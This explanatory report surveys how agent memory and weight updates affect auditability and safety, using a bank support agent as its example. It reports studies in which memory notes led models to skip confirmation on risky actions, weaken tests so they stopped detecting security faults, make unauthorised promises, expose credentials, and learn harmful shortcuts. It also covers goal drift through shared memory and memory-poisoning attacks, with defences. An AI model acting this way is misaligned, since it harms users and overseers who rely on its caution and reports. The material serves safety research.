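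*Externalise the Memory* (Tu, 2026), a study from Nikon's American research company, gives a reason for caution about moving lessons into weights. Tu registered the hypotheses and main tests before training. A simulated robot arm had to reach a cube, and a model had stored lessons and camera images from earlier attempts. Training on the actions and lessons together did only 1 point better than training on the actions alone. Giving a trained model the stored lessons as context raised its success rate by 34 points. An untrained model given the same lessons succeeded 48% of the time, so the training itself added little or nothing.

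Tu suggests that training taught the arm an average correction, while a retrieved lesson could supply the correction for the current situation. Similarly, training might make the bank's agent more likely to freeze cards in general, when the lesson was about stolen ones. The experiment is inconclusive because it was too small to detect a modest benefit from training and used only one short training recipe. Also, on a harder task, the advantage of retrieval was only 6 points, which could be chance.

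### When can the notes go?

Finishing a training run doesn't show that the model has learned the lesson. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ENGRAM*, therefore make two separate decisions about each skill. A skill may enter training if the model already performs it fairly well, or if the store has at least two successful demonstrations by a stronger model. Its records leave the searchable store only if training actually used examples of the skill and the new model passes this test on examples held back from training:

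score of the new model without notes − score of the old model with notes ≥ δ

The new model's score must also exceed a minimum. The margin δ can be slightly negative if the operator accepts a small drop in performance in return for a smaller memory store.

In a test with 600 records for answering questions from Wikipedia, three of five skills passed. One failed because the new model did worse than the old model with notes. Another had improved but still scored below the 50% minimum. The table compares this method with alternatives, using F1, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers:

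| Records that left the searchable store | Records still searchable | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 71.1 |
| Those whose skill passed the test | 269 | 70.9 |
| The same number, chosen at random | 269 | 67.6 |
| Nearly all, straight after training | 13 | 66.8 |

The test let the system set aside more than half of the records with almost no loss. But 584 of the 600 records came from the benchmark's official training answers, which are probably more reliable than an agent's own work.

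Keeping some notes improved success rates even after training. On the household chores in ALFWorld, the original model with notes succeeded 82.1% of the time, the trained model without notes 85.1%, and the full system, which kept notes for skills that still needed them, 90.3%. The full system read 43% fewer input tokens than the original model with notes, but took about 50% longer per task.

ENGRAM's test checks single actions or answers, so the bank would need other tests before it released a new model. It should run whole cases, including cracked cards. It should also repeat old tasks unrelated to cards, because distillation can do damage outside the subject it teaches. Behrouz and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which student models learned mathematics from a teacher that saw extra information, such as worked solutions. The students expressed less uncertainty, and their performance on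 unfamiliar problems fell by up to 40%.

If the bank intends to keep correcting the agent through notes, it should also test whether notes still work after training. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, a note changed the agent's next action in 42% of the steps tested before training, but in only 15% to 22% after training on the same items. Much of that drop is harmless, because the agent already does what the note recommends. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent would follow a new note that contradicted its training.

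### Private data and the original text

According to Letta, a company with many users can either train a separate model for each person or mix everyone's experience in shared weights and risk revealing one customer's details to another. Adapters make separate models cheaper, but the company would still have to store and test an adapter for each customer.

It is safer to train only on lessons about the work and keep facts about people in each customer's notes. The lesson "Freeze a stolen card before ordering a new one" needs no name or account number. The March transcript behind it contains both, so the bank should remove them before generating training examples. It should then check the examples, since the model that writes them may copy details from the transcript. The bank could also add an invented customer to the training data and test whether the new model reveals that customer's details.

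ENGRAM's test does not measure privacy, as Yang and colleagues point out, and the records removed from the searchable store remain in an archive.

If the agent begins to freeze the wrong cards, the bank can search that archive for the lesson that caused it, correct the text and train again from the earlier weights. When a better model comes out, the bank can repeat the process with the same lessons. To do this, it needs to save the generated examples and the version of the teacher as well as the notes. But the archive also preserves any personal data in the transcripts, so a customer's deletion request has to cover the archive, the examples and possibly the trained model.

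### What is in use

The methods described here for moving notes into weights come from research papers, none of which reports using its method in a released product. Among released products, Cursor's completion model comes closest, but it learns from programmers' reactions rather than an agent's notes. Anthropic's dreaming changes only text, not weights. Developers may privately distil their own agents' notes into the next model they train, but outsiders would have no way to see this.

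A company that runs an open model could try this now, since Ye and colleagues have published their code. The bank could sensibly start by training an adapter on a few old and frequent lessons, while keeping the notes in the store in case the new model fails its tests.

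## Can people audit what an agent has learned, and can they trust it?

If the bank keeps its stolen-card lesson in a memory store, a compliance officer can search for "stolen", compare today's text with last month's and delete a line. Once the bank has trained the lesson into an adapter, nobody can read it directly, so the officer has to give the model test cases and infer from the results what it learned.

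### The case for text

Letta makes the fullest case that people can read and debug text memory directly, while problems in changed weights can be found only through systematic tests. Letta has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells text memory, but the survey *Always-On Agents* agrees, and adds that an edit to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it.

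Changing a model's weights also makes its earlier test results out of date. A released model has benchmark results, safety reviews, integration tests and sometimes outside approval. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that these all apply to one exact file, and argues that losing them costs a company more than the computing time for training. Tablan and colleagues likewise count a new safety evaluation among the costs of every weight update.

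Adding a note to an agent's memory doesn't change the model's weights, so the documentation still matches the model, but it may no longer match the agent's behaviour. An auditor therefore has to predict from the notes what the agent will do, which is much harder than reading them.

### From the note to the action

*The Memory Trap*, by researchers at Princeton and Anthropic, tested how notes from harmless work affect later decisions. Claude models did small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the model asked for confirmation, the user told it to go ahead without checking, and the model wrote a note about the user. The model then got a high-stakes task in a new session. The task's details, if the model checked them, would give it a reason to ask first. In one task, a $1.2 million payment run was set to go to an unverified account.

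The table shows how often each model acted without asking, averaged over 200 such tasks:

| Model | No memory | Transcript of the chore | Its own note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.5% | 33.4% | 80.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.5% | 17.0% | 53.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8.2% | 11.4% | 38.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.3% | 15.7% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.8% | 2.3% | 4.9% |

A careful reader could have objected to many of these notes. A model rated 93% of them as broader than the user's instruction, including "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions". But narrower notes were only slightly safer. Notes with the broadest permissions led to unsafe actions 86.0% of the time, compared with 79.1% for notes in the three narrowest of the five categories. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also became less careful because of its notes, although only 15% of them contained a standing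 rule, compared with 69% to 94% for the Claude models.

A note that is correct for the tasks it came from can mislead an agent on later ones. In another experiment, the models repaired outdated software tests and recorded that the program was frozen and the test should be updated. They then worked on programs with real security faults and correct tests. In 82% of cases, Sonnet 5 with its notes changed the test so that it no longer detected the fault, compared with 3% without memory and 1% with the raw transcripts. On a benchmark whose tests contradict the specification, notes of this kind raised Opus 4.8's cheating rate from 29% to 74%, but Fable 5's only from 18% to 19%.

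The researchers designed these tasks to expose the problem, and the harness loaded the one relevant note every time, so the percentages don't measure how often such failures happen in real use. They do show that a note can cause failures even if a reviewer approves its wording.

Agents also ignore notes. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) altered the stored experience of agents running on ten models and found that their behaviour did not always change to match. In the phone experiments described earlier, a note usually left the agent's next action unchanged. So an auditor can't assume that a good note protects the bank or that a bad one endangers it. Since models also differ in how readily they follow advice, the bank would have to recheck its notes whenever it switched models.

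### Harmless notes that combine badly

An auditor who reads entries one at a time will miss problems that arise only when the agent uses several together. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office assistant that had handled two authorised emails, one offering an employee £15,000 in severance pay and the other offering a colleague £25,000. Its memory summarised the offers as a range. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had authorised.

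To measure such failures, the researchers had to separate the effect of memory from changes in the work itself. They did it like this:

1. The agent works through a long series of ordinary office tasks, and the researchers copy its memory after every 200.
2. They put the same 40 requests to the agent with each copy. The agent can't save anything during this test.
3. They give the same requests to the same model without memory.
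4. A failure counts only if the agent with memory gives an unsafe answer, the one without memory gives a safe answer, and the unsafe content can be traced to the memory.

In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, agents generally failed more often as their memory grew. Systems that searched broadly across their whole history reached failure rates of roughly 30% to 50%, while a system that used mainly recent material stayed at about 10% to 20%. These rates are far above what an office should expect, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a trial run. But the upward trend also appeared with randomly chosen requests, and it remained when the researchers shuffled the order of the earlier tasks.

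They also tested agents on programming work with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In all seven combinations of model and software, agents exposed passwords or other credentials more often when they had more unrelated, routine notes. No agent pointed out that its actions were unsafe.

Human auditors can't check every pair of notes by hand, because a store of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 pairs. Sampling doesn't help much. If one note in 1,000 is dangerous by itself, an auditor who reads 200 at random has an 18% chance of seeing at least one. Searching works only if the auditor knows what to search for.

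A program can instead check the notes when the agent uses them. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that looks at each request and the retrieved notes before the agent answers. It caught 97% of the failures in the medical simulation and 98% in the university one, but its scores imply that about half of its warnings were false alarms. A support desk would need a person or a program to handle those.

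### What a test before release can miss

Developers mostly test a model before it has any memories from the job it will do. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay in an online forum's series on continual learning, argues that such tests will reveal less as agents accumulate months of experience. Developers could give the model invented memories for the test, but it would be hard to imitate real ones, which record how one event led to another over a long period. They could also regularly test copies of the agent's memory after release, but this would be expensive.

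This second option looks manageable for the bank. Once a month it could copy the store, run a fixed set of card cases with the copy and with an empty store, and investigate any case the agent fails only with the copy. The office simulations used essentially the same method.

How serious the problem is depends on the kind of learning. The essay distinguishes agents in three respects, each a matter of degree:

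- **Bounded or unbounded.** With bounded updates, the agent stays fairly close to the version that the developer tested. With unbounded ones, it can drift any distance from it.
- **Legible or inscrutable.** People can read a text file, but they can't read a change to the weights in the same way.
- **Individual or shared.** A memory may affect one copy of an agent or all of them.

People can read the bank's notes, and deleting them restores the agent that the developer tested. But every session on the support desk shares the notes, so one bad note can affect thousands of customers. According to the essay, updates are most dangerous when they are unbounded, inscrutable and shared.

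The essay's main concern is that an agent's goals could change after release. Developers can choose training tasks that encourage good behaviour, but an agent that learns on the job adapts to whatever the job rewards. The essay compares this to people becoming less honest about their time when they bill by the hour. An agent might also think about conflicts between its goals, settle on a simpler principle that overrides some of them, and save that conclusion for later sessions.

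Shared memory could then pass a changed goal to other copies of the agent. Goals that involve influencing the future might spread most easily, because an agent with such a goal has a reason to pass it on. This is a disadvantage of storing what an agent learns as text, since an agent can copy a file much more easily than a model's weights.

The essay also describes benefits. A monitor could read an agent's memory as well as its reasoning and actions. Developers could correct bad behaviour soon after it appeared, and an honest agent that remembered its past actions could explain them better. A companion essay, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, therefore urges researchers to favour forms of memory that people can read and edit.

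Most of this is argument, but experiments have tested parts of it:

| Claim | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Ordinary experience can make an agent less safe | Measured in simulated tasks |
| An agent can turn a passing request into a lasting goal | Measured on a small scale. After a user said to prioritise speed on one chore, 77% to 99% of the Claude models' notes on this recorded a standing goal |
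| An agent will revise its deepest values by reflecting on them | Argument |
| Harmful goals will spread through shared memory | Argument |
| Tests before release become less informative | Argument, supported by the rise in failures as memory grows |
| Readable memory makes monitoring easier | Mostly argument, with early support from the monitor that checks retrieved notes |

### How experience changes safety behaviour

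*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for self-improvement that leads to unintended harm. In one experiment, a coding agent using the open model Qwen3-Coder-480B worked on real software bugs for three rounds and distilled strategies from its attempts. The researchers then asked it to write harmful programs. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

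Nobody had planted anything harmful in that memory. The researchers suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience, but comparing agents with and without strategies can't rule out that other long texts about coding would have a similar effect.

A second experiment gave seven models 40 invented histories from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, in which a shortcut had earned good ratings. The models followed the shortcut against the interests of the customer or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, and never did so without these histories in memory. One medical agent advised a person who had been shot to take deep breaths. The researchers wrote the histories to encourage the shortcut, so the result measures how vulnerable the models are, not how often they would learn such shortcuts themselves.

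In a third test, an agent did learn one by itself. It handled simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly got much worse. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds please customers. A monthly audit of the bank's agent could easily come too early or too late to prevent a change like this.

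Training can erode safety too. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* points out that catastrophic forgetting can affect a model's safety training as well as its abilities. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on self-generated tasks gradually became less safe. A short course of safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

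Memory is easier to repair because deleting it restores the original behaviour, but making it safe without deleting it is harder. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%.

A later study, *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), found that the decline depends on what agents store. Agents that stored only their refusals complied with the fewest harmful requests, but also refused legitimate ones more often. Storing completed tasks made agents less safe, and storing a mixture of the two gave results in between.

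*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) started with memory stores that contained both correct and misleading entries, then had simulated users praise risky shortcuts and complain about cautious answers. In tasks that required tools, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 73.5% to 94.0% over three rounds. Without the biased feedback, it rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. When agents only had to answer questions, giving them a tool to correct their memory worked better than giving them safety instructions. The tool and the instructions together cut one large Qwen model's rate of unsafe answers in the first round from 76.9% to 20.4%. In tasks that required tools, the same combination only reduced the rate from 77.1% to 69.5%.

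Among current models, Fable 5 rarely skipped a confirmation because of its notes, while Sonnet 5 did so in more than a third of cases. These studies use different tasks, however, so they can't show whether a current model would refuse less often after three rounds of fixing bugs, as Qwen did in 2025.

### Memory poisoning

Memory poisoning is deliberate, unlike the cases above, which involved ordinary experience or biased feedback. An attacker gets text from an untrusted source into the agent's memory, and the agent later treats it as trustworthy. Suppose a customer submits a document with the false statement that business accounts need no identity check. If the bank's agent saves this as a fact, it may treat it as the bank's own rule in a later session. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) contrasts this with attacks on agents without memory, where the damage is limited to a single request.

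Summaries make the problem worse. When an agent condenses a web page into a note, it may leave out where the information came from, so only the agent's own words are left to check later. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) compares this to laundering.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents and found that, without defences, planted memories shifted 55% to 67% of their responses towards what the attacker wanted. When there was no attack, the agents got 91% to 97% of their tasks right, so an ordinary performance test would not have revealed the weakness. A filter for unusual entries reduced the attackers' success rate to 43%, and cleaning the text of entries reduced it to 27%. Accuracy without an attack was 94% with the filter and 93% with text cleaning.

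Defences that inspect the content of memories can miss false ones, because a false statement can look just like a true one. In the tests for *Utility Under Attack*, content screening rejected none of 360 false memories.

The alternative is to judge an entry by its origin. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that a confident tone can earn a false entry a high trust score, and proposes the rule

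trust = min(trust in the source, trust in the content)

If the bank's system gives the customer's document 0.2 for its source and 0.9 for its convincing wording, the entry gets the lower score, 0.2, rather than the average, 0.55. The system also has to pass the low score on to any summary of the document, or the laundering problem returns.

*Forget to Improve* (2026) reports that, in tests with small models, tracking the origin of memories cut the success rate of planted entries from about 80% to zero and kept them from spreading between agents that shared memories. Tracking worked less well when the attacker could forge the origin. In *Utility Under Attack*, the system ranked memories by adding a score for origin to the score for relevance. This worked in some conditions, but in another it did no better than having no defence. A likely reason is that a very relevant entry can make up for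 a bad source when the scores are added, which the minimum rule prevents.

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what four defences cost when nobody is attacking:

| Defence | Effect on harmless material | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the text | None | 0% |
| Checking the origin | None | 0% |
| A model that looks for anomalies | Blocked 0.4% of turns | 1.5% |
| A model that re-ranks retrieved memories | Dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged | 3.0% |

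All four together used 4.5% more tokens. None of them measurably lowered accuracy, although the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. The re-ranking model withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason to withhold only two of them.

These drawbacks are small, but a strict rule about sources would also block useful information from customers, who are an untrusted source but the only ones who can tell the bank that they are travelling next week. The bank could let notes from a customer affect that customer's own case but never its general procedures. Checking where a note came from also doesn't protect against the failures in *The Memory Trap*, where the source was the agent's legitimate user.

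### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act addresses systems that keep learning after release, but its strict rules apply only to high-risk uses. Replacing stolen cards is probably not one of them. The rules would apply if the bank used a similar agent to judge people's creditworthiness, which the Act lists as a high-risk use.

Article 15, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III*, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A loan agent that treats its own past refusals as precedents would be an example. The article also requires high-risk systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour. It mentions poisoning of training data but not of memory stores, though the general duty seems broad enough to cover memory poisoning too.

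Under Article 43, a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements, and must pass a new one after any "substantial modification". CERRE, a European research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that a modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes from continued learning don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and the assessment covered them.

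New notes could therefore count as a substantial modification even though the weights stay frozen, because the definition concerns the whole system. CERRE lists revised system prompts and additional data sources as changes that may affect compliance, and a memory store resembles both. A note about a branch's opening hours would hardly matter, but notes that led the loan agent to reject more applicants from one group might well require a new assessment. The exception would be if the effect stayed within limits the provider had set and tested beforehand. To use that exception, a provider would need to specify what the agent may learn and how far its decisions may shift, then check that the decisions stay within that range.

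It is less clear who would be responsible. A company that substantially modifies somebody else's high-risk system takes on the provider's legal duties. If the bank buys a loan agent that rewrites its own notes, the bank and the seller could each argue that the other made the change. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the loan agent, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.
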